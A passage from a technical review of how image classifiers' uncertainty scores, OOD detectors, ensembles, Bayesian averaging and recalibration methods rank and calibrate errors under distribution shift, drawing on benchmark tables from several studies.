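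The full-spectrum setting no longer penalizes a detector for accepting a blurred dog that the classifier gets right, but it also rewards accepting one that the classifier gets wrong, because the label still doesn't depend on the classifier's prediction. If we add 100 inputs from new classes to the 100 clean inputs with 10 errors and the 100 shifted ones with 50, a perfect full-spectrum detector rejects the new classes and accepts all 60 errors on known ones. A score that ignored blur, as this setting requires, could even be a worse guide to those errors than an ordinary detector's score. Zhang and colleagues write that the blurry dog "should be recognized as dog nonetheless". That is a reasonable aim for the classifier, but we can't safely assume that the classifier achieves it.

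Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, vary covariate shift and concept shift separately and by degrees. For covariate shift, they use the corruption severities of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. For concept shift, where the inputs come from new classes, they sort CIFAR-100 into ten groups by how far the class names are in meaning from those of CIFAR-10. They also split a measure of the network's certainty, its highest logit minus the average logit, into two factors. They expect the first, the length of the feature vector, to shrink under corruption. They expect the second, which depends on the angles between that vector and the weights for each class, to respond to new classes.

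Two separate numbers could help a car distinguish dusk from an unknown object, which makes them more useful than a single alarm. But Tian and colleagues assume that confidence should be low whenever the distribution shifts. That assumption is reasonable for severe corruption, which nearly always lowers accuracy, but it fails for a robust model or a harmless shift such as the partly cloudy sky.

The failure label counts an accepted input as a mistake only if the classifier's answer is wrong, so it needs no boundary between "in" and "out". For an input from a new class, the answer is always wrong. In the example with 300 inputs, a good score would place the 160 wrong predictions above the 140 right ones, wherever the inputs came from. A pooled test still depends on the mix of inputs, since 100 of the 160 errors come from new classes and a detector that finds only those has an error AUROC of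 0.81. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend testing new-class shift separately from other shifts. They also recommend leaving the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs out of that test, because the standard OOD test rewards a score for accepting them.

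## Do detectors of unfamiliar inputs also predict errors?

In principle, a score can recognise every unfamiliar input and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Two studies from 2022 tested how far this is true of real detectors. Postels and colleagues took methods that their inventors had judged largely by OOD detection and measured how well these methods rank errors as images degrade. Jaeger and colleagues compared how well scores from four research fields identify a classifier's mistakes. Both studies focus on error ranking, which Postels and colleagues call "calibration".

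### Uncertainty in a single pass

Ensembles and dropout run a network several times for each image. Deterministic uncertainty methods run it once, with fixed weights, and usually compute uncertainty from its features. These are the numbers the network produces just before its final prediction. On a data-centre graphics processor, Postels and colleagues measured 0.36 milliseconds per image for a plain network and 5.17 for Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes. The deterministic methods took between 0.35 and 0.55 milliseconds, which makes them attractive for a car that must label every frame as it arrives.

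Such methods depend on features that change when the input becomes unfamiliar. But a classifier learns to discard information its task doesn't need, and an unfamiliar input may differ from the training images only in that information. Its features then resemble those of familiar images. Researchers call this feature collapse, and it is why the network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs features similar to those of cats.

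Feature collapse doesn't always harm error ranking. If a network has learned to ignore brightness, a car at dusk gets the same features as a car at noon, and the network labels it correctly. A detector that uses these features won't flag the dusk image as unfamiliar, though there is no error to detect. But if darkness hides a pedestrian, the features may match those of an empty road, and no score computed from them can reveal the mistake.

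### Two ways to prevent feature collapse

Some methods try to make distances between features mirror distances between images. For any two images x₁ and x₂ and a feature extractor f, they aim for

c₁ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ c₂ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

If c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is 2, two images that are 10 apart must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the image from causing large changes in the features.

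A gradient penalty encourages this by adding λ(‖∇f‖ − 1)² to the training loss, which pushes the features' rate of change towards 1. It roughly triples training time, because each update must differentiate through a gradient. Spectral normalization takes less compute. It limits how far each layer can stretch its input by rescaling the layer's weights according to their largest singular value.

Spectral normalization alone gives only the upper bound. The lower bound also requires residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most L, then x + g(x) preserves at least a fraction 1 − L of the original distance. With L = 0.6, each block preserves at least 40% of the distance between two inputs.

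These guarantees are weaker in practice. Postels and colleagues chose the strength of each constraint by validation loss. For SNGP and DDU, two methods that use spectral normalization, this gave limits of 6 or 7 per layer, and the lower bound is uninformative once L exceeds 1. For DUQ, which uses the gradient penalty, the best weight λ in their image-classification settings was zero, which turns the penalty off.

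The distances are also a problem, since most of these methods compare images pixel by pixel. A slight change in light alters every pixel in a photograph of a street, while adding a distant pedestrian in a dark coat alters only a few, even though the pedestrian matters far more to the driver.

Other methods make the features retain more information instead of choosing a distance. In reconstruction, a second network redraws the image from its features, so the features have to preserve details such as colour and brightness. In contrastive training, the network learns to match two altered copies of one image and tell them apart from other images, so its features have to keep what is specific to each image.

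### From features to a score

The table shows how the main methods in the comparison combine a protection against feature collapse with an uncertainty score.

| Method | Protection against collapse | Uncertainty is high when |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification) | gradient penalty | the features are far from every class centre |
| SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process) | spectral normalization | the outputs of a Gaussian process give little support to any class |
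| DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) | spectral normalization | the features have low density under the best-fitting class |
| MIR (Maximally Informative Representations) | reconstruction | the features have low density under all classes combined |
| DCU (Deep Contrastive Uncertainty) | contrastive training | the features have low density under the best-fitting class |
| PostNet (Posterior Network) | an entropy term in the loss | the features have low density under the best-fitting class |

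DDU, MIR and DCU fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's features after training, so the density doesn't affect which class the network predicts. DUQ predicts the class with the nearest centre, and updates the centres as a running average during training. These updates were unstable with 100 classes, and DUQ failed to converge on CIFAR-100.

PostNet learns a more flexible density for each class and turns it into a count of evidence. The count is 1 plus the number of training images in the class times the density of the input's features under that class. With 5,000 images per class and a density of 0.01 under "cat", the count for "cat" is 51. If the other nine counts stay at 1, the probability of "cat" is 51/60, or 85%. Far from the training data, every count falls back to 1, and the ten classes get 10% each.

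SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, which gives each logit a variance that grows as the features move away from the training data. The implementation that Postels and colleagues used then divides the logits by √(1 + k × variance), with k set to 30 in their image-classification tests. For two classes whose logits differ by 3, the confidence is 0.93 at a variance of 0.01 and 0.68 at a variance of 0.5. This works like temperature scaling, except that the temperature rises with distance from the training data instead of staying constant. SNGP's score still depends on the logits, so it reflects both how unfamiliar an input is and how far the top logit exceeds the others.

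### Ranking errors on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a pool of clean images and corrupted copies at every severity. The accuracy column is for clean images only. An rAULC of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means a random one.

| Method | Accuracy | Error AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.882 | 0.782 | 0.708 |
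| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.829 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.833 |
| SNGP | 0.903 | 0.833 | 0.766 |
| DCU | 0.945 | 0.794 | 0.706 |
| MIR | 0.889 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| PostNet | 0.882 | 0.784 | 0.676 |
| DUQ | 0.860 | 0.773 | 0.614 |
| DDU | 0.884 | 0.673 | 0.441 |

Dropout and ensembles were best at giving errors higher uncertainty than correct predictions. SNGP achieved about 60% of dropout's gain in error AUROC over plain softmax, in less than a tenth of dropout's running time. The other deterministic methods did no better than the entropy that can be computed from any classifier's predictions, except that DCU, MIR and PostNet had slightly higher error AUROCs. Those three had a lower rAULC than softmax, which suggests that they left more errors among their most certain predictions.

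Pooling should have helped the density scores, since it favours any score that rises with corruption. That makes DDU's 0.673 look worse still.

These methods had done better on small problems. An earlier version of the paper tested them on rotated images of clothing, where softmax entropy had an rAULC of 0.071, against 0.243 for an ensemble, 0.418 for DUQ and 0.484 for dropout. Results in that version also varied widely between training runs. On CIFAR-10 with added noise, softmax entropy averaged 0.434 with a standard deviation of 0.174, so small gaps between methods mean little.

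On rotated digits, stronger protection against feature collapse clearly helped only MIR, whose rAULC rose with the strength of the reconstruction term (a correlation of 0.76). For DUQ, rAULC fell as the gradient penalty got stronger (a correlation of −0.83). If feature collapse were the main obstacle to ranking errors, stronger protection should have helped DUQ too.

### Good detection with ordinary error ranking

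Postels and colleagues also tested how well the same networks distinguished familiar images from photographs of house numbers, which contain none of the networks' classes. The table shows these results beside those for error ranking on corrupted images.

| Method | CIFAR-10: OOD AUROC | CIFAR-10: error AUROC | CIFAR-100: OOD AUROC | CIFAR-100: error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.794 | 0.978 | 0.750 |
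| Deep ensemble | 0.937 | 0.850 | 0.741 | 0.824 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| MIR | 0.916 | 0.790 | 0.809 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.818 |
| DUQ | 0.843 | 0.773 | – | – |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.809 | 0.635 |

DCU is the clearest example of a method that detects unfamiliar inputs well but is not much better than plain softmax at predicting errors. It flagged images of house numbers as unfamiliar almost perfectly, yet on corrupted images its error AUROC was only 0.012 higher than softmax's, and its rAULC was 0.002 lower. Dropout was much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs but was the best at ranking errors.

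Detection and error ranking agree more in the rest of the CIFAR-10 results. Of the 21 pairs of methods, 15 are in the same order on both tasks, mostly because DUQ and DDU did badly at both. The two tasks agree less on CIFAR-100, where five pairs are in the same order, nine are in the opposite order and one is tied. The ensemble was the worst at detecting house numbers and the best at ranking errors. DDU detected house numbers better than the ensemble but was the worst at ranking errors.

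The comparison is limited because the detection columns use new classes, while the error columns use corrupted images of known classes. It shows that success on the usual detection benchmark is a poor guide to error ranking under gradual shift, but not whether DCU detected the corruption and flagged the wrong images or failed to detect it.

Postels and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on two other sets of unfamiliar images, STL-10 and CIFAR-100. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so a classifier can label most of its images correctly, and a low OOD AUROC on STL-10 is not clearly a fault. The ensemble scored 0.875 on STL-10 and 0.758 on CIFAR-100. Every other method except DDU scored higher on CIFAR-100 than on STL-10, so the ensemble's two values may be swapped. The published version contains the same numbers.

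### Fading light in the simulator

For semantic segmentation, Postels and colleagues tested softmax, dropout, ensembles, SNGP, DDU and MIR on corrupted photographs of real streets (Cityscapes-C) and on the simulated drives in which the sun gets lower or the rain gets heavier (CARLA-C).

| Method | Cityscapes-C: error AUROC | Cityscapes-C: rAULC | CARLA-C: error AUROC | CARLA-C: rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
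| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

On CARLA-C's simulated drives, plain softmax scored 0.001 higher than SNGP in error AUROC and 0.005 higher in rAULC. These gaps are small enough to call a tie, although the paper says SNGP was the only deterministic method to outperform softmax entropy consistently, including on CARLA-C. Dropout ranked errors best on the corrupted photographs, but its rAULC on the simulated drives was 0.088 below that of softmax. Even the ensemble beat softmax there on only one of the two measures. The simulated drives are the paper's most realistic gradual shift, and on them softmax, which takes the least compute, did about as well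 as any other method.

Their example images suggest that softmax does less well. With the sun 5° below the horizon, four models labelled the whole sky as "building". The plain softmax model was the most confident in this mistake and was uncertain mainly along the edges of objects. The two findings are compatible, because a score pooled over all altitudes of the sun can be high even if the ranking fails at the darkest few.

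DDU did slightly worse than guessing on CARLA-C. This may be because dusk changes a road's features even when the network still labels the road correctly, so low density marks right answers as often as wrong ones. Resolution may matter too, since the density scores come from a coarse feature map that has to be enlarged to the size of the image, which could blur the edges. But MIR enlarges its scores in much the same way and still reached 0.744, so resolution can't be the whole explanation.

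### Was DDU tested fairly?

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DDU, had reported much better detection. On CIFAR-10, it gives DDU OOD AUROCs of 0.979 for house numbers and 0.913 for CIFAR-100 images, while Postels and colleagues obtained 0.663 and 0.638. The two papers' results for SNGP on house numbers are much closer, at 0.940 and 0.925, so the test images alone can't explain the gap for DDU.

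Several differences between the two studies could have caused this. Mukhoti and colleagues used a wider network with 96% accuracy on clean images, against 88% for Postels and colleagues, and slightly altered the standard residual architecture to make its features more sensitive. They also computed each class's mean and covariance directly, whereas Postels and colleagues report training the Gaussian mixture for 100 epochs in their CIFAR-10 settings. Postels and colleagues used public code for DUQ and SNGP but list none for DDU.

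DDU was mostly a poor detector in these tests, so its result is weak evidence that good detectors rank errors badly, while DCU's result is stronger evidence.

Another objection is that density is only one of DDU's two scores. Mukhoti and colleagues use density for epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty. They show why both are needed with Dirty-MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits to which they added ambiguous ones, such as a shape that could be a 4 or a 9. Clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities, so density alone could not identify the digits the network was most likely to get wrong. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* therefore already gave a reason to expect what Postels and colleagues found. *probly* (2026) still describes DDU as a pair of scores.

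Using the pair as intended would mean rejecting low-density inputs and ranking the rest by entropy, which should find more errors than density alone. But under gradual shift, the density threshold would still discard blurred images that the classifier labels correctly. Mukhoti and colleagues plot OOD AUROC against corruption intensity, but this score rises when a method flags corrupted images, whether or not the classifier mislabels them.

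*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) tested DDU on Pascal VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, using measures that depend on errors, including how often inaccurate predictions are uncertain. Those are the right kind of measure, but Pascal VOC has no graded shift. DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, while an ensemble took 876 milliseconds and had nearly identical segmentation quality.

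### Why density misses errors

Postels and colleagues say the ranking is poor because density scores ignore the predictive distribution, the probabilities that the network gives to the classes. For example, suppose a network computes a single feature, centred on 0 for cats and on 4 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An image at 2 could equally well be a cat or a dog, but one at −2 is clearly a cat, because it is even further from the dogs than a typical cat is.

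| Feature | Probability of "cat" | Density under the best-fitting class | Density under both classes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| −2 | over 99.9% | 0.054 | 0.027 |

A score like DDU's gives the two images the same uncertainty, although one is equally likely to be a cat or a dog and the other is almost certainly a cat. A score like MIR's is worse, since it ranks the clear cat as more uncertain than the ambiguous image. Softmax entropy ranks them correctly. With more features, the density can also fall because of differences irrelevant to telling cats from dogs, such as a change in background colour.

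Their other explanation is that deterministic methods treat the network's weights as known. In a Bayesian treatment, the distribution of features z averages over all the weights θ that fit the training data:

p(z) = ∫ [∫ p(z | x, θ) p(x) dx] p(θ) dθ

Deterministic methods use one set of weights instead of averaging over many. Networks that fit the training images equally well may disagree about a blurred image, and ensembles and dropout measure this disagreement.

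This explanation can account for why ensembles and dropout did well on CIFAR-10-C, but not for why density did worse than softmax entropy, which also comes from a single set of weights. It also doesn't fit the results on CARLA-C, where softmax beat dropout. The missing predictive distribution explains more of the results, including why SNGP beat the other deterministic methods.

### A partial reply

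The group behind PostNet responded in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023). They cite the limitations that Postels and colleagues found and argue that careful design can improve such methods. They tested NatPN, the successor to PostNet, and DUE, a relative of SNGP that also places a Gaussian process on the features.

Replacing the small residual network that extracted features with a more recent convolutional one almost halved NatPN's Brier score on CIFAR-100 and raised its accuracy from 80% to 88%. Pretraining on ImageNet also improved accuracy, the Brier score and OOD detection for both methods. But the Brier score depends on both calibration and accuracy, so these results don't show whether the methods' uncertainty estimates became better at identifying errors.

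Their findings on feature collapse are more relevant to gradual shift. Reconstruction did not prevent collapse, because features that the task didn't need could still disappear. Distance constraints reduced collapse and improved OOD detection on simple datasets, but they lowered accuracy on shifted images. For example, a network trained on plain handwritten digits did worse on coloured ones if the constraint forced it to keep information about colour.

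Detection can conflict with robustness. If a network ignores colour, it labels coloured digits correctly but can't detect that they are coloured. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features useless for the task introduce spurious correlations. An engineer who wants good answers at dusk may therefore have reason to accept some feature collapse, if another score can find the remaining errors.

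### One test for four research fields

Jaeger and colleagues make three criticisms of how researchers evaluate uncertainty scores. The first is that researchers in misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and predictive uncertainty all claim to catch a classifier's failures, but each field uses its own measures and baselines. For example, ConfidNet, a method that learns to predict the probability given to the true class, had a higher error AUROC than dropout on ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had a slightly better AURC, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score separates errors from correct predictions.

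They also object that most tests cover few causes of failure. Several fields tested almost only on ordinary test images, while OOD detection tested only on new classes. Even "near" OOD tests leave out blurred or differently lit images of known classes, which are even closer to the training data. Finally, they object that OOD tests reward recognising outliers, although the stated purpose is to find wrong answers.

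The FD-Shifts benchmark covers six image-classification problems: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs, tissue slides, and BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broader categories. The shifts include 15 corruptions at five severities, slides from another hospital, new classes, and unfamiliar varieties of known classes, such as an ape species absent from the training images.

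FD-Shifts compares the highest softmax probability, the entropy, the highest logit, several scores based on dropout with 50 passes, and three methods that train a network to estimate its own reliability. For vision transformers, it also includes the Mahalanobis distance, which was a leading OOD detector at the time. It doesn't include deep ensembles, SNGP or DDU, but the Mahalanobis distance closely resembles DDU's density, except that all classes share one covariance matrix. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the vision transformer, and lower is better.

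| Test | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar varieties | 70.0 | 158 |
| BREEDS, unfamiliar varieties | 105 | 159 |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 model, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 model, new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
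| House-number model, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| Wildlife, new species | 267 | 360 |

The Mahalanobis distance was worse on every shift that kept the known classes. It was better on most shifts that added new classes, but not on the wildlife shift. This is stronger evidence than DDU's result that detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors are different tasks, because the detector worked reasonably well on the task it was designed for.

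Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature reliably beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Their baseline includes softmax probabilities averaged over dropout passes. Some other methods did better on individual tests. For example, with a convolutional network on slides from another hospital, ConfidNet scored 132 and plain softmax 143, where lower is better.

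### Dropout depends on the network

With convolutional networks, averaging over dropout passes lowered the AURC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 93.0 to 81.4, which agrees with Postels and colleagues' finding that dropout ranks errors well. With the vision transformer, it raised the AURC from 9.77 to 18.2 on those images and from 62.5 to 304 on tissue slides from another hospital. We can't tell from AURC whether dropout damaged the predictions or their ranking, but an engineer can't assume that a result for dropout on one architecture holds for another.

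Changing the classifier affected AURC far more than changing the score. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network's AURC ranged from about 81 to 98 depending on the score, while the transformer's was 9.77 with plain softmax. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the transformer did better because it was more accurate, while its error ranking was about as good as the convolutional network's. Part of the gap may exist because the transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet and the convolutional networks were small.

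FD-Shifts also tested whether epistemic scores find errors under shift better than aleatoric ones. With dropout, the mutual information measures how much the passes disagree, and the expected entropy measures how uncertain each pass is on average. Expected entropy found errors better, although one would expect disagreement to work better on unfamiliar inputs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images the AURC (lower is better) was 80.6 for expected entropy and 88.2 for mutual information, and on wildlife of new species it was 175 and 218. In these tests, the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty did not help in choosing a score.

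### Rounding errors in the baseline

Many comparisons may have underrated plain softmax because of a rounding error. With two classes and a margin of 18, the confidence differs from 1 by about 0.000000015, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. A prediction with a margin of 25 also gets a confidence of 1, so the two can't be ranked by confidence.

Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82% of the vision transformer's predictions on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the error AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.889 to 0.944 on BREEDS, without changing any predictions. They recommend either higher precision or a temperature above 1, which shrinks the margins before the softmax. The rounding error probably doesn't explain the softmax results of Postels and colleagues. It hardly affected Jaeger and colleagues' convolutional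 networks at 32 bits, and Postels and colleagues also used entropy, which retains the small probabilities of the other classes.

They also turned other scores into probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the score to the chance that the prediction is right. Some of these probabilities, including those from the Mahalanobis distance on the transformer, were about as well calibrated in the numerical sense as softmax. Platt scaling keeps the order of the predictions, so it can't improve a poor ranking of errors.

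### What later work changed

The main later challenge to FD-Shifts is about its measure, AURC. In 2024, Traub and colleagues criticised AURC for its heavy penalty on confident errors and proposed AUGRC as a replacement. For a fixed classifier, AUGRC ranks scores exactly as error AUROC does. Narrow wins in FD-Shifts, such as 80.6 against 81.4, therefore depend on the choice of measure, but a gap like 70 against 158 is less likely to come from AURC's weighting of errors alone.

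Softmax also looks less satisfactory in more recent work. In 2026 satellite tests by Lehmann and colleagues, its error ranking became much worse under cloud. They also tested a Gaussian process on frozen features, which resembles SNGP, but their results for it concern numerical calibration. It therefore remains unclear whether SNGP's modest advantage in error ranking would hold on current models.

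## Which methods keep uncertainty tied to error under shift?

Few uncertainty scores beat plain softmax at ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong under shift, so researchers mostly try to improve the softmax probabilities. They average several networks, change the training loss, correct the probabilities after training, or start from a network pretrained on broad data. Nearly all the studies below measure numerical calibration, using ECE or the Brier score, so they give little evidence about how well these methods rank errors.

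### Why averaging lowers confidence

Training constrains a network's predictions only on the training images, which many settings of the weights fit equally well. One network may recognise cats mainly by the outline of their ears, and another by the texture of their fur. Both cues are visible in a sharp photograph, so the networks agree. Blur may remove the texture first, making the second network's predictions unreliable while the first still answers correctly.

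Suppose three networks that know only cats and dogs each give "cat" a probability of 0.90 on a sharp photograph. The ensemble's confidence is then also 0.90. On a blurred copy, they give "cat" 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30. The third network now predicts "dog" at 0.70, so the members' average confidence is 0.73, but the averaged probability of "cat" is only 0.60. For M networks with probabilities p_m,

max_k (1/M) Σ_m p_m(k) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m max_k p_m(k)

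The left side is the ensemble's confidence, and the right side is the average confidence of its members. They are equal if all members share a top class, and otherwise the ensemble is less confident.

Averaging the probabilities predicted by an ensemble's members never raises confidence above the members' average, and it lowers confidence where they disagree about the answer. This helps if a shift has made the members overconfident. On clean images, the ensemble can be underconfident even if its members are well calibrated, because averaging tends to raise accuracy while lowering confidence.

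Ensembles had the lowest ECE on heavily corrupted images in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that ensembling either improved calibration or left it about the same on the street scenes of Cityscapes, but the gains were modest compared with those from corrections applied after training. Averaging probabilities raised the Dice score, a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, from 71.7 to 78.1, and averaging logits raised it to 79.4. The same pattern held on corrupted street scenes.

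### When exact Bayesian averaging does worse

If averaging ten networks helps, averaging over every network that fits the data might seem better still. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, which is a distribution over the weights w before seeing any data. The training data D turn it into a posterior, p(w | D), and predictions average over that:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) approximated it closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method for drawing sets of weights from the posterior that takes a lot of computation. They compared the result with a single network trained in the ordinary way and with an ensemble of ten.

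The Bayesian average often did best on clean images and worst on corrupted ones. With a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, it was over 5 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the same network with ordinary training. At the highest severity of pixelation, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for ordinary training.

In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image. A weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the training data provide no information about it, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each network drawn from the posterior therefore has a random value for that weight. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes the weight towards zero because it doesn't affect predictions on the training data.

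Suppose a corruption raises 100 of these black pixels from 0 to 1. If the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1, a neuron connected to all 100 pixels receives a random extra input with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. This input is different in every sampled network and is unrelated to the digit. In the ordinarily trained network, the extra input is close to zero.

The same happens along any direction in which the training images don't vary. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise to the digits along the 50 directions with the least variation, the Bayesian average got worse but the ordinary network hardly did. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation. This also explains why noise did more damage than rotating or shifting the digits, which changes the images along fewer of the constant directions.

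The Bayesian average also had a much higher ECE than the ensemble under heavy corruption. Its ECE was lower than a single network's on average, but higher on impulse noise and pixelation at severity 5. Disagreement between models is useful only if it occurs where predictions are likely to be wrong, and here much of it came from pixels that don't matter to the answer.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average ordinarily trained networks, in which the penalty for large weights pushes unused weights close to zero. Without the penalty, these weights would keep their random starting values. Dropout also stays close to ordinary training. The finding is therefore not an argument against the usual approximations, but it undermines the assumption that making them more exact would improve them under shift.

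Izmailov and colleagues also proposed a fix, a first-layer prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. If the inputs have variance σ_i² in direction i, the prior's variance is ασ_i² + ε, where ε is a small constant. On CIFAR-10, this was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched the ensemble on log loss and ECE, though it was still less accurate than a single network on low-contrast images. All of these tests used small networks because HMC is so slow.

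### Eight tasks and 420 models

The broadest comparison of remedies under natural shift is by Roschewitz and colleagues, who covered eight tasks:

| Task | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | the subgroups within each class |
| Animals and objects (Entity30) | 30 | the subgroups within each class |
| Wildlife cameras (iCam) | 182 | location, frequency of species |
| Photographs (DomainNet) | 345 | photographs give way to sketches, paintings and clip art |
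| Breast density in mammograms (EMBED) | 4 | scanner |
| Disease in chest X-rays (CXR) | 2 | scanner, patients, prevalence |
| Diabetic eye disease (RETINA) | 5 | equipment, patients, prevalence |
| Tumours in tissue slides (CameLyon) | 2 | staining procedure |

For each task, they trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained foundation models, plus a fifth foundation model for the four medical tasks. They repeated this with each of five training losses, producing 420 models, and then applied ten methods of correcting the probabilities after training. These shifts have no severity scale, so each result compares only two conditions, before and after the shift.

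### Losses that discourage certainty

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which is the log loss on the training labels. It rewards a network for moving the probability of the correct class ever closer to 1. Label smoothing removes this incentive by changing the target. With C classes and smoothing λ, the target for each class becomes

ỹ_k = (1 − λ) y_k + λ / C

With ten classes and λ = 0.05, the target for the true class is 0.955 instead of 1, and the target for each other class is 0.005.

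Entropy regularisation keeps the original targets but rewards the network for spreading its probabilities. It subtracts α times their entropy from the loss, with α often set to 0.1. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies confidently:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Under focal loss with γ = 3, a training image at p = 0.5, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true class, contributes about 820 times as much to the loss as one at p = 0.9. Under cross-entropy it contributes less than 7 times as much, so cross-entropy puts relatively more weight on pushing the second image's p towards 1.

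None of these losses uses shifted images, so they can reduce overconfidence under shift only by making the network less certain in general. Roschewitz and colleagues found that, among models trained from scratch and not corrected afterwards, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of models trained with cross-entropy. Neither method worked as consistently on its own.

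Recalibrating the networks after training removed most of the difference between the losses. No loss then consistently beat cross-entropy, so an engineer who can recalibrate a network has little reason to train it with a different loss. The combined loss is more useful when nobody will recalibrate the model later.

### Fitting the correction on noisy images

Engineers normally fit a temperature on clean held-out images. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, damage the held-out images first:

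1. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean held-out images, and take 1/C as the accuracy of guessing.
2. Choose ten evenly spaced accuracies between the two. For a ten-class network that is 91% accurate, these are 10%, 19%, 28% and so on up to 91%.
3. For each target, search for the amount of Gaussian pixel noise that brings accuracy to that level.
4. Pool the ten noisy copies with their labels and fit the correction on the pool.

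They tried this with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, which learns a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. If predictions at confidences between 0.90 and 0.95 are right 70% of the time, it may replace all those confidences with 0.70. They tested on other types of shift, such as rotation, shear and the ImageNet-C corruptions. The table gives the average ECE over these shifts for six of their eleven networks.

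| Network | No correction | Temperature, clean | Temperature, noisy | Isotonic, clean | Isotonic, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNetB7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |
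| ImageNet, Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |

Fitting on noisy images improved isotonic regression for all eleven networks and temperature scaling for nine. The paper claims an improvement for every architecture, but for VGG19 on ImageNet, the temperature fitted on noisy images doubled the error. The method also reduced ECE on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of familiar objects from unusual angles and against new backgrounds.

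These averages include severe shifts. The CIFAR-10 distortions increased until accuracy was close to chance or they reached their maximum strength, and the ImageNet corruptions at full strength cut accuracy from 75% to between 6% and 57%. On clean ImageNet images, the temperature fitted to noisy images was about as badly calibrated as no correction, while isotonic regression kept its calibration. Tomani and colleagues suggest that a single temperature isn't flexible enough to suit both clean and severely distorted images. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can barely change high confidences while lowering middling ones. This works if clean images mostly get high confidence and corrupted ones don't.

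Isotonic regression can lower accuracy substantially when there are few held-out images, because it may change which class ranks first. It also gives every prediction on the same step the same confidence, so those predictions can no longer be ranked by how likely they are to be wrong. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of dozens of post-training corrections, measures both how much each method improves calibration and how much predictive performance it loses, which is a better test than ECE alone.

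### Choosing a correction from unlabelled images

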